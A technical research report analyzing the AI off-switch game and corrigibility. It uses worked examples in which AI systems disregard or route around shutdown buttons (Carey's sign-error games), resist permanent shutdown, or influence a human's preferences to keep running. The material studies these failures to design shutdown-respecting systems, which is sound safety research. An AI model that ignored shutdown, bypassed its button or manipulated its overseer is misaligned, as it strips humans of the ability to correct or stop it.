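Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't learn both a person's wishes and their blind spots from the person's behavior without further assumptions. They explain behavior by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. A planner and a reward function fit a person if, together, they produce exactly what the person does.

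Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behavior, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce that behavior whatever the reward is. Take a human who never presses the shutdown button:

| What the human wants | How the human acts on it |
|---|---|
| The AI to keep running | Does what serves this wish |
| The AI to stop | Always does the opposite of what would serve this wish |
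| Nothing in particular | Leaves buttons alone regardless |

All three accounts predict the same behavior in every round, so playing more rounds can't show which is correct. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the AI knows exactly what the human would do in any situation, and even then it can't tell which account is correct.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. If an account of what someone wants and how they plan fits their behavior, so does the account that reverses both, and the reversal adds very little to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. The three accounts in the table are also close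 to the simplest possible.

A realistic description of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include the details of their biases. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument relies on examples and is not proven, and the formal results also require a reasonable choice of programming language.

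In the worked example of the theorem, the AI assigns a 1% probability to the human being contrary, which means pressing the button in 95% of rounds when continuing is good and staying quiet in 95% of rounds when it is bad. A contrary human who wants the AI to stop behaves exactly like an ordinary human who wants it to continue. The AI's odds that continuing is good therefore never rise above 99 to 1, however many quiet rounds it sees. At a harm ratio of 100 it would stay off forever, and at a harm ratio of 50 it would eventually run. The outcome depends on the 1%, which the designer chose and the human's behavior can't correct.

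Contrary humans are not a major concern, but inattentive ones are common, and economists have long known that choices alone don't separate what people want from what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this result to 1993. Without further restrictions, the same choices are compatible with many combinations of rewards, beliefs and degrees of patience. Researchers who already know one of these can infer more about the others. For example, a player who serves in a match presumably wants to win, so their choices show what they believe about their chances. When an overseer is quiet, the AI knows neither whether they approve of its actions nor whether they have seen the ones they might object to.

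Economists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, who care a great deal about whether something happens today or tomorrow but little about whether it happens in 100 days or 101. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behavior of such people isn't enough to identify the policy that would be best for them. For example, a manager who keeps putting off switching off a troublesome system until tomorrow would look much like one who is happy with it.

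Despite these problems, an AI may still be able to learn values from people. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions would allow an AI to infer the rest. The slip rate in the worked example and the noisily rational human are both assumptions of this kind. But the designer has to supply them, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a complete account of how behavior relates to preferences would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

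### A sign error in the reward function

Designers can also make simpler mistakes, and Carey devised a series of small games to test whether a human can still stop the AI when they do. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or begin a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The programmers enter this formula correctly with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, they type a plus sign instead of the minus, and the AI, which never suspects an error, believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

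To the faulty AI, the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever θ is. When the human orders the safe action, the AI can only put this down to a slip, so the order tells it nothing about θ. In 5% of games the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. If everything else goes as well as it can, the human averages

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05,

and would be better off without the AI.

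Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the AI has begun the risky action but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0 to the human. The table shows what happens in each version of the game.

| Version | What a faulty AI does | Best the human can achieve on average |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for itself whether to obey the button | Carries on | A loss |
| The programmers have hard-coded the AI to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
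| Hard-coded, but the AI can go around the button | Avoids the button | A loss |
| As above, and the AI receives 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an AI without the error | 0 |
| As above, but the AI receives only what it expected from continuing, and avoiding the button costs it 0.01 | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding the button gains it 0.01 | Avoids the button | A loss |

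The human gets 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the AI ignores the first order. An AI without the error takes the safe action, which is worth 1, while an AI with the error shuts down, which is worth 0. With hard-coded obedience, a human who also allows the risky action whenever θ is 0 can get 1.45 on average (0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1).

Like the AI in the worked example, the faulty AI bypasses the button because it is sure that any press would be a mistake. Rewarding it for shutting down removes the motive, but a large reward makes every AI shut down, including those that work properly. If the reward exactly matches what the AI would otherwise expect, tiny incentives decide the outcome. Carey suggests that an AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power, and a gain of 0.01 is enough to bring back the loss of 50.

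Whether the human loses on average depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the sign error had a probability below about 5.9%, the human would gain on average even without a button. The faulty AI would behave the same way, though, and the human would still lose 50 whenever θ was 1. More learning wouldn't help either, since a faulty AI that discovered that θ is 1 would favor the risky action even more strongly.

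Milli and colleagues' test for missing features would miss some errors of this kind. Carey imagines a human who repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, and an AI whose programmers have accidentally given both actions the same label. During the trial period the AI predicts the human perfectly, because the human always chooses an action with that label. It passes the test, starts acting on its own, and performs the bad action in every later round. If the good action were shutting down, the AI would ignore every later order to do so, while its records showed complete agreement with the human.

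Carey objects that the theorems about the off-switch game hold only if the AI's beliefs are correct, whereas people want a shutdown button for when something has gone wrong. Any button needs some part of the system to work, but it needn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being correct. Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously and which should be able to override the rest of the system's decisions. Even if the designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere, the AI should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within CIRL but doesn't provide a description.

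### When the AI knows something the human does not

An AI may bypass its off switch even if its programmers made no mistakes and the human is perfectly rational. The first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and gives each player some private information.

In the paper's main example, a human asks an AI to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI writes code that works on one version only, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

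| | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the human has to decide without knowing which kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running it is worth an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human agrees. The average over both versions is 1.

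The players do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code has an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does better. The AI bypasses the human half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

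Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI's code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. A human on version 1.1 can then safely approve type B, but only if they can be fairly sure that a question means type B. If the AI asked about everything, the average would fall to 7/6. The paper shows that the AI's best behavior in this example is the same even if the human infers nothing from being asked.

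*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar effect in a game where asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI asks only when it has seen a warning sign, the human can infer the warning from the question and respond to it. If the AI asks in every situation, the human learns nothing from being asked and has to apply the same correction every time.

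If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, always asking is among the best strategies. In the file example, full communication would raise the average to 2, because the human could refuse every program that doesn't fit. When communication is only partial, allowing the AI a larger set of messages can make it ask less often, as some of the paper's examples show. Partial communication is probably the realistic case, since a capable AI may have seen far more than it could explain in a reasonable time.

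The paper also proves that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Repeated play moves the players from the first situation toward the second. Suppose the human in the file example makes the same request every day and keeps the same operating system. The first time the AI asks about modern code, the answer reveals the version. From then on, the AI knows everything the human knows and also what kind of code it has written, so it no longer needs to ask.

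By definition, these strategies give the human the highest average payoff, so it isn't obvious that anybody should object to them. According to the paper, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize that payoff may still be a concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. The examples were built to prove that these effects are possible, so it is uncertain how often such cases arise in practice.

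### Reading the human's actions as signals

A wrong model of the human can also make the AI learn too little from what they do. The robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game may ignore the human's only useful move because it assumes the human builds as if alone. The proposed remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose moves to inform it. This works fully when each goal has moves that an informative human would make only for that goal, and making them doesn't leave the human worse off. The robot then learns the goal from a single move, and finding its best strategy takes no more computation than if it had known the goal from the start.

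Other researchers had doubted this way of reading people because it may fail badly if the human isn't trying to send a signal. The block game shows that the doubt is justified. Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the human wants the shape with a block on top, and the human builds as if alone. A robot that models this correctly always builds the shape with a block on top and is wrong 25% of the time. A robot that expects signals builds the side-by-side shape whenever the human places a block at the side. A human who wants a block on top still places one at the side half the time, so this robot is wrong 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time.

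Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot that expects signals still gives the human more control, whether or not its model is accurate. This is true in the block game. The human could have prevented all of that robot's mistakes by putting the block on top, but a human who wants the side-by-side shape cannot prevent the other robot's mistakes. A designer may reasonably accept more errors if people can learn to avoid them.

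The method doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, where pressing the button and not pressing it already mean different things. The AI disregards a press because it thinks the human pressed the button by mistake, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof applies to a human whose errors have become vanishingly rare.

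## Treating the human's utility as something that changes

An AI that assumes the human's wishes are fixed can explain a press of the shutdown button after a long silence only as a mistake. If those wishes can change, the press could also mean that the human used to want the AI to continue and no longer does. The silence is not evidence against a recent change, because it came before the change. This is the best case for the 2016 comment's proposal to model the human's utility as changing over time.

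The remedy also fits how people behave, because their preferences change. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI so convinced that somebody loves vanilla ice cream that a request for chocolate doesn't sway it. It reasons that the person may be biased against admitting to such plain tastes. An AI that expected tastes to change could bring the chocolate. Overlooking a change does far more harm in the worked example. Suppose the human stays quiet for 100 rounds, then turns against continuing and presses the button in every round. The AI that assumes a fixed utility earns about 100G before the first press, then ignores the first 98 presses and does 9,800G of damage at a harm ratio of 100.

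### Adding a change rate

This extension of the worked example is the report's own. Between one round and the next, there is a probability h that continuing switches from good to bad for the human, or from bad to good. If the AI ends a round with probability p that continuing is good, it starts the next round with probability (1 − h)p + h(1 − p). In terms of odds, x becomes

((1 − h)x + h) / (hx + 1 − h).

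The human then presses the button or stays quiet, and the AI multiplies or divides its odds by 19 as before. The result of the formula stays below (1 − h)/h, however large x is. With a change rate of 1%, the AI therefore never starts a round with odds above 99, because there is always a 1% chance that the human has changed their mind since the last round.

| Quiet rounds so far | Odds at the start of the round, fixed utility | Same, after a press | Odds at the start of the round, 1% change rate | Same, after a press |
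|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 15.9 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 361 | 19 | 74.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 361 | 92.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6 trillion | 320 billion | 93.8 | 4.9 |

Because the human sometimes makes mistakes, the odds level off slightly below the ceiling, at about 94. One press lowers them to about 4.9, so the AI obeys the first press whenever the harm ratio is above 4.9, even after a million rounds without a press. With fixed utility, no harm ratio is high enough to ensure this.

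At a harm ratio of 100, the human's answer now decides what the AI does in every round from the second onwards, compared with only two rounds when utility was fixed. The AI also has a lasting reason to keep the button working. After a long silence, leaving the human in control is worth about 0.89G per round, while disabling the button and continuing regardless would lose about 0.07G.

The change rate reverses a surprising result from the fixed-utility example, where the AI was usually quicker to disregard a more reliable human. It limits how far silence can raise the odds, but a press from a reliable human still lowers them a great deal. For the AI to always obey the first press, the harm ratio must be above about 19 if the human slips in 20% of rounds, but 0.1 is enough if the human slips in 0.1% of rounds.

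A rate of change that suits one level of stakes may not suit another. If the rate is too low, the evidence from rounds in which the human didn't press the shutdown button can still outweigh a press. If it is too high, the AI never becomes confident enough to continue, even when the human permits it.

| Harm ratio | The AI always obeys the first press if changes are more frequent than | The AI never continues, even with permission, if changes are more frequent than |
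|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 21 rounds | No such limit |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 rounds | 1 in 6.5 rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million rounds | 1 in 56,000 rounds |

When a mistake would be disastrous, assuming even a very low rate of change is enough to keep the button working. But at a harm ratio of a million, an AI that assumes a 1% change rate would never run. That is the right choice if the human really changes that often, because the human misses 5% of the changes, and the average loss from those would be about 560 times the gain from continuing. If the human changes much less often, the AI is needlessly useless. Setting h above the true rate inflates the AI's uncertainty, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found makes an AI less helpful beyond a certain point.

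Even at a harm ratio of 100, the AI loses some good rounds to mistaken presses. After a mistaken press, one quiet round raises the odds only to about 90, so the AI stays off for a second round before it resumes. If continuing is good throughout, it loses roughly a tenth of its rounds this way, which seems a small loss compared with disregarding 98 presses.

A changing utility can also give the AI a reason to resist shutdown, if shutdown is permanent. If the AI is certain that the human will always oppose continuing, it loses nothing by shutting down for good. But if the human has a 1% chance of changing their mind each round, there is a 63% chance that they will do so at least once in the next 100 rounds, so the AI would rather stay on, do nothing and wait for permission. The designer could remove this motive by having the AI assume that people only turn against continuing. The ceiling on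 the odds would stay the same, but an AI that had seen many button presses would be very slow to believe that the human wanted it to resume.

### The same rule in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use this formula to study how people and animals judge a world that may change as they watch it. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived it for an observer who must decide which of two sources is producing a stream of noisy data. They write it in log odds, so evidence adds instead of multiplying, and call the change rate the hazard rate, h. When h is zero, the observer keeps adding up all the evidence, like the AI with fixed utility. When h is one half, the observer ignores everything but the latest observation. For values between these, belief levels off at a boundary of log((1 − h)/h), which is the logarithm of the ceiling in the worked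 example.

The ideal observer forgets faster when it is more confident. With h at 1%, odds of 2 fall only to 1.97 between rounds, but odds of 1,782, which the AI reaches after a long silence and one more quiet round, fall to 94. The AI can therefore still learn normally while it is unsure.

Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, give the formula in plain odds and let the rate of switching from good to bad differ from the rate of switching back. Only the first rate limits how confident the AI can become that continuing is good. A designer worried about the button therefore mainly needs to know how often people who are happy with the AI turn against it.

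People seem to follow something like this rule. In one of the experiments by Glaze and colleagues, participants saw a star on a screen and had to say which of two triangles it came from. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that varied from 5% to 95% across blocks of trials, and nobody told the participants the rate. They adapted to it, though imperfectly. The rates that best explained their choices correlated at 0.72 with the true rates. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness* describes another experiment, in which about 77% of participants, despite their mistakes, did better than an error-free rule that gave all past evidence equal weight, as if the world never changed.

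None of these observers had a shutdown button to obey, and the change rate is known in their models, whereas an AI would have to estimate it. Research on assistance games has also begun to allow for change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference differ in every round. The human sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant responds and sees the reward. The assistant learns how best to respond to each human action instead of estimating one fixed utility function.

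Their learning algorithms run efficiently and, in the long run, achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. The researchers also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

However, this guarantee is too weak to protect a shutdown button. Suppose the human opposes continuing in 1% of rounds and the harm ratio is 100. The model requires rewards between 0 and 1, so continuing is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, and staying off is worth about 0.99. An assistant that ignored every press would still get 99% of the best possible reward. The algorithms may do much better than guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't rule out such an assistant.

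### Gradual change and even stakes

The change rate works well at keeping the AI responsive to its shutdown button in the worked example because continuing can suddenly become disastrous. If the human's utility drifts gradually and the possible losses are no larger than the gains, the utility must change much more to keep the AI responsive.

In the off-switch game with a noisily rational human, the AI's belief about the human's utility can be modeled as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AI then waits for the human's decision only if σ² > 2βμ, where β measures how noisy the human's choices are. If μ and β are both 1, σ must exceed √2, or about 1.4.

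Now let the action's worth to the human take a random step between rounds, with an average of zero and a variance of q. In each round, the AI also gets a reading of that worth, for example from the human's other behavior, with a noise variance of r. This calculation, too, is the report's own. If P is the variance of the AI's belief just before a reading, the reading reduces it to Pr/(P + r), and the next step adds q. The variance settles where the two effects balance:

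P = Pr/(P + r) + q.

With r = 1, the solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2.

The AI hasn't seen the new reading when it decides whether to wait, so it waits if P is greater than 2, which requires q to be greater than 4/3. A typical step is then at least 1.15, which is more than the action is worth on average. With steps that large, an action worth 1 today has about a one in five chance of having negative value tomorrow, and few people's tastes are that unstable.

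Slower drift does little to make the AI wait. If a typical step is 0.1, σ settles at about 0.32, and the AI waits only for actions with a mean worth below about 0.05. For more valuable actions, the step needed to make the AI wait is a smaller fraction of the action's worth, but still large. For an action with a mean worth of 10, a typical step would have to be about 4.4.

A simpler case shows why the two calculations differ so much. The human still has a β of 1 and the action is worth 1, but instead of drift there is some probability that the human has turned against the action since the last round. If the action would then be worth −100, the AI waits when this probability is above about 0.27%. If it would be worth only −1, the probability has to be above 27%. In both cases the human presses by mistake 27% of the time when the action is good, so the AI loses the same amount by waiting. Waiting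 also protects against the bad outcome, but when that outcome is a hundredth as bad, it has to be about a hundred times as likely to justify the loss.

Modeling the human's utility as changing therefore helps most when the stakes are high, which is when people most need the shutdown button. An AI choosing between hotels of similar quality might still book without asking, but the human would lose little. However, the AI may misjudge the stakes. If it believes a disastrous action is only slightly bad, assuming a realistic rate of change won't make it wait.

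### What has changed when the human presses

People can start to object to an AI for reasons other than a change of values. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, list changed circumstances, new information and spontaneous decisions as reasons people switch goals mid-task. In their example of changed circumstances, a robot is helping a mason lay bricks when a rainstorm stops the outdoor work. The crew moves inside to put up drywall, so the robot should stop mixing mortar, though the mason still wants a finished building.

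If Alice used to love expensive hotels and now finds them vulgar, her values have changed. If she discovers that the assistant has been sending her private data to every hotel since the first booking, she has noticed a fact she had missed. She always cared about her privacy, and the hotels haven't changed.

Philosophers similarly distinguish changes in what people believe from changes in what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of somebody who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may switch brands without caring any less about their teeth. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income could explain even addiction and fashion, without any change in tastes. According to *Preferences*, it is doubtful that every change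 of preference fits this pattern. But if many do, a designer could often keep the human's utility function fixed and model the changes as changes in beliefs or circumstances.

The worked example represents only whether continuing is good for the human at the moment, and h is the probability that this switches. The example therefore covers both changes in the human's values and changes in circumstances that the AI can't see, such as a rainstorm, because the AI can't tell the two apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that even an AI that knew the human's utility function exactly might need an off switch, because the human may know some crucial fact about the world that the AI doesn't.

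A constant rate of change is a poor model when the human's utility depends on circumstances the AI can see, such as the weather. The AI would forget a little of what it has learned on every dry day, and no more when the rain starts. CIRL can already handle this case with a fixed utility function, because the reward depends on the state of the world as well as on what the human cares about. An AI that had learned only that bricklaying is good in dry weather would have little reason to disregard a press of the shutdown button in the rain.

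Ghose and colleagues built a robot that cooks with a person and is more selective about what it forgets. When the person's actions no longer fit any single recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed and works out which earlier actions could still matter. Chopped vegetables, for example, are useful for both a salad and a stew. In tests with up to 30 recipes, it identified the new goal quickly and did better than three other methods, two of which assumed that goals never change. The robot had no shutdown button, but the same approach could let an AI keep most of what it knows about a person while becoming less certain that it still has permission to continue.

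Newly noticed facts do not fit the change-rate model, because continuing was bad all along and only the human's knowledge has changed. Suppose continuing is equally likely at the start to be good or to have a hidden flaw, and the human has a 1% chance per round of noticing any flaw. Until then, the human responds as if continuing were good. At a harm ratio of 100, the AI should stay off for the first 458 rounds, because early rounds without a press are weak evidence that there is no flaw. But a flaw that nobody has found after hundreds of rounds probably doesn't exist, so the AI grows more confident that continuing is good, and after 476 rounds without a press it disregards one. Modeling facts that the human may notice later delays this effect far beyond the three rounds in the original example, but it does not cap the AI's confidence.

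If Alice pressed the button because she had just noticed a fact, but the AI thought her preferences had changed, it might still obey. However, it would conclude that she had been happy with its earlier work and see no reason to repair the damage. After enough rounds without a press, it would also suppose that she had changed her mind back and start sending out her data again.

### An AI that can change the human

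So far, the AI has had no influence on how the human's utility changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI can influence those changes. The paper's model describes a person by a cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates an outcome. This makes the model very general, but persuading Alice with a good argument, misleading her and changing what she values can all look alike in it.

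In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will keep showing him conspiracy theories, despite the initial −100, whenever it has more than two steps.

The AI in the worked example also scores each round by what the human wants in that round, so it would have a similar motive if it could influence the human. Suppose the human has turned against continuing, and the AI can spend one round changing their mind. With a 1% change rate, the new attitude would last for 100 rounds on average, each worth up to G by the human's new standard. If the human's utility were fixed and the AI knew this, persuasion could not make continuing any better for the human. Letting utility change therefore removes one reason for the AI to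 ignore the button, but it may also give the AI a reason to influence the person who presses it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. They also prove that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Some reward the AI for influence that the person may not want, and others are so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

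One alternative is to judge everything by what the person wanted at the start. This would protect Bob if the AI met him before he believed in conspiracies, but if he already believed in them, the AI would keep him believing them. It would also be a strange rule for a shutdown button, since the AI would ignore a human who at first wanted it to continue and later wanted it to stop.

Yet people sometimes want their earlier wishes to bind them. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. An AI built like the one in the worked example would treat this as a change in her utility and place the order.

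## Why a changing utility is hard to learn

The commenter who proposed a changing utility in 2016 thought that learning might become insurmountably difficult without some information about how the utility changes. The AI in the worked example knew the change rate, but a real AI would have to estimate it from the same presses and silences that it uses to work out what the human wants now.

### What the AI has to forget

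An AI that expects the human to change can't rely on old evidence for long. At a change rate of one half, only the current round counts, as in the earlier coin toss example, so the AI learns nothing lasting from even a thousand rounds with the same human. This AI obeys every press unless the harm ratio is tiny, but at a harm ratio of 100 it never runs, because a quiet round raises its odds only to 19.

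The AI forgets more slowly when the change rate, h, is lower. While it hears nothing from the human, the part of its confidence above 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2h each round. At a change rate of 1%, that part halves in about 34 rounds, so an AI that was 95% sure that continuing is good would be about 73% sure. At a rate of 10%, the same drop takes about three rounds.

Forgetting does more damage when the AI has to learn more than a yes-or-no answer. In the off-switch calculation with gradual drift, an action's worth to the human moves by about 0.1 per round, and the AI's readings of that worth have a typical error of 1. If the worth never changed, averaging 10,000 readings would reduce the error to 0.01. With the drift, the error never falls below about 0.31, about the same error the AI would have after ten or eleven readings of a fixed worth.

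A designer can set the pace of forgetting with a single number, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) do in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model of a society full of personal AI assistants, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it every round:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current values.

If the user's values move steadily in one direction, the estimate lags them by 1/λ rounds. The assistants in the model see those values exactly, so a large λ doesn't make their estimates less accurate. When observations are noisy, a small λ helps by averaging over more of them. At a λ of 0.1, the estimate is 10 rounds out of date and about as precise as the average of 19 observations. At 0.01, it is 100 rounds out of date and about as precise as the average of 199.

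*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyzes an algorithm that adjusts its estimate of a reward function in steps of constant size. Constant steps let it track a reward that jumps at random, without being given the probabilities of the jumps. If the steps shrank over time, the algorithm would eventually hardly respond to new data. Someone still has to choose the step size, and a good choice depends on how often the reward jumps.

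### Learning how often the human changes

The AI could also learn the change rate instead of starting with one. Suppose it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and can tell in hindsight whether the human has changed. After n rounds without a change, it uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of a change before the next round as 1/(n + 2). The odds that continuing is still good are n + 1 to 1, and the AI disregards a press once n + 1 is more than 19 times the harm ratio. At a harm ratio of 100, this takes about 1,900 rounds, compared with three when utility was fixed. At a ratio of a million, it takes about 19 million rounds, compared with six.

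So an AI that learns the change rate eventually runs into the original problem, because a human who has never changed gives it good reason to think they never will. The delay is much longer and grows in proportion to the harm ratio, because the odds rise by one per round instead of multiplying by 19. A designer could prevent the problem by setting a minimum change rate, but that minimum is the kind of information the commenter thought the AI would need, and the AI hasn't learned it from the human.

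### A slip or a change of mind

In practice the AI often can't tell whether the human has changed, least of all when the first press switches it off for good. Suppose the human starts out in favor of continuing, slips in 5% of rounds and has a 1% chance per round of changing. The chance of a press in the first round is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059,

or 5.9%, and it hardly moves for as long as the human stays quiet. A human who never changes but slips in 5.9% of rounds would press almost exactly as often.

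| | Slips in 5% of rounds, changes in 1% | Slips in 5.9% of rounds, never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press per round | About 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Chance that the press is right | About 17% | None |
| Average value of continuing for one more round after a press, harm ratio 100 | −16G | G |

The two accounts predict the same button presses but call for opposite responses. An observer who saw only how long each game lasted would need more than a million games to favor the right account by 19 to 1, while an AI that is permanently shut down sees only one game end.

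Permanent shutdown removes the evidence that would soon distinguish the two accounts. If play went on after the press, the human would press again in the next round with a probability of about 21% under the first account, because they may really have changed, but still only 5.9% under the second. By a rough calculation, two dozen presses with one further round after each would give odds of 19 to 1 between the two accounts. A human who has changed also goes on pressing for about 100 rounds on average, and slips could not plausibly produce such a run.

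The AI can collect this evidence without continuing its task, because the evidence lies in what the human does next. The need for evidence therefore isn't necessarily a reason to let the AI stay on. In the original version of the worked example, pressing the button keeps the AI off only until the next round, and the human responds again in every round, so the AI can keep learning after a temporary shutdown stops its work. People could also write down why they pressed the button and give their notes to the designers of the next system.

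The ambiguity also helps keep the AI responsive to its button, because it prevents the AI from learning what would make it ignore a press. Since both accounts predict the same presses, no number of quiet rounds can lead the AI to prefer one of them, and it keeps whatever weight its designer gave to the possibility of change. At a harm ratio of 100, a weight of about 6% is enough to make it stop at the first press, whether that comes after ten rounds or a million.

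### Rewards that may change at every step

If the human's utility can change in any way from one round to the next, those changes can explain any behavior. The AI could suppose that continuing was bad in every round where the human pressed the button and good in every round where they didn't, and that the human never made a mistake. This explanation would fit every past round but wouldn't help the AI predict the next one.

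Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a general version of this result. They consider a person who tends to choose better actions more often, much like the noisily rational human, and an observer who knows exactly how likely each action is at every step. Whatever those probabilities are, the following rewards would produce them:

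r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ·E[ν_{t+1}(s′)].

Here π_t(a|s) is the chance that the person takes action a in situation s at step t, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. The function ν is how much the person expects to gain from each situation onward. The observer can't see ν, and it can take any value before the end of the game. Different choices of ν give different rewards but the same behavior.

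Someone who lets an AI finish a backup and then switches it off may have been happy to have it running and then changed their mind, or may have wanted it off all along but tolerated it to get the backup finished. The AI cannot tell which from these actions, even if it knows how the person turns wishes into actions, so this problem is additional to the one with irrational humans.

Shehab and colleagues get a usable answer by assuming that the rewards changed as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. It extends each stretch of time for as long as one fixed reward function can explain the behavior, then begins a new stretch. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes and does so in a reasonable amount of computing time.

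The algorithm was tested on simulated agents that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, with rewards that changed at five random times. The table gives averages over ten sets of rewards.

| Runs observed | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

In all these runs, the rewards changed at the same five times. A person who lives with an AI goes through their changes of mind only once, so the AI would have a single run to learn from. With too little data, the algorithm found fewer changes than there really were, and never more. An AI that missed a change in this way would treat a human who had turned against it as one who had made a mistake. Preferring the fewest changes is sensible for studying past behavior, but for a shutdown button it leads back toward assuming the fixed utility that caused the problem.

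Other methods make different assumptions about how goals change. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, review earlier methods that assume goals vary smoothly, switch at constant rates or depend on the last few places an animal has visited. Their method, PRISM, assumes that an agent switches among a handful of fixed goals and trains a small neural network to infer the active goal from the agent's history.

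Ten thirsty mice explored a dark maze for seven hours. With a single goal, PRISM gave their moves a typical probability of about 42%. With three goals, which corresponded to finding water, going home and exploring, this rose to about 52%. The network receives each move as input before assigning it a goal, so these figures measure how well the goals explain the moves in hindsight more than how well the model could predict them.

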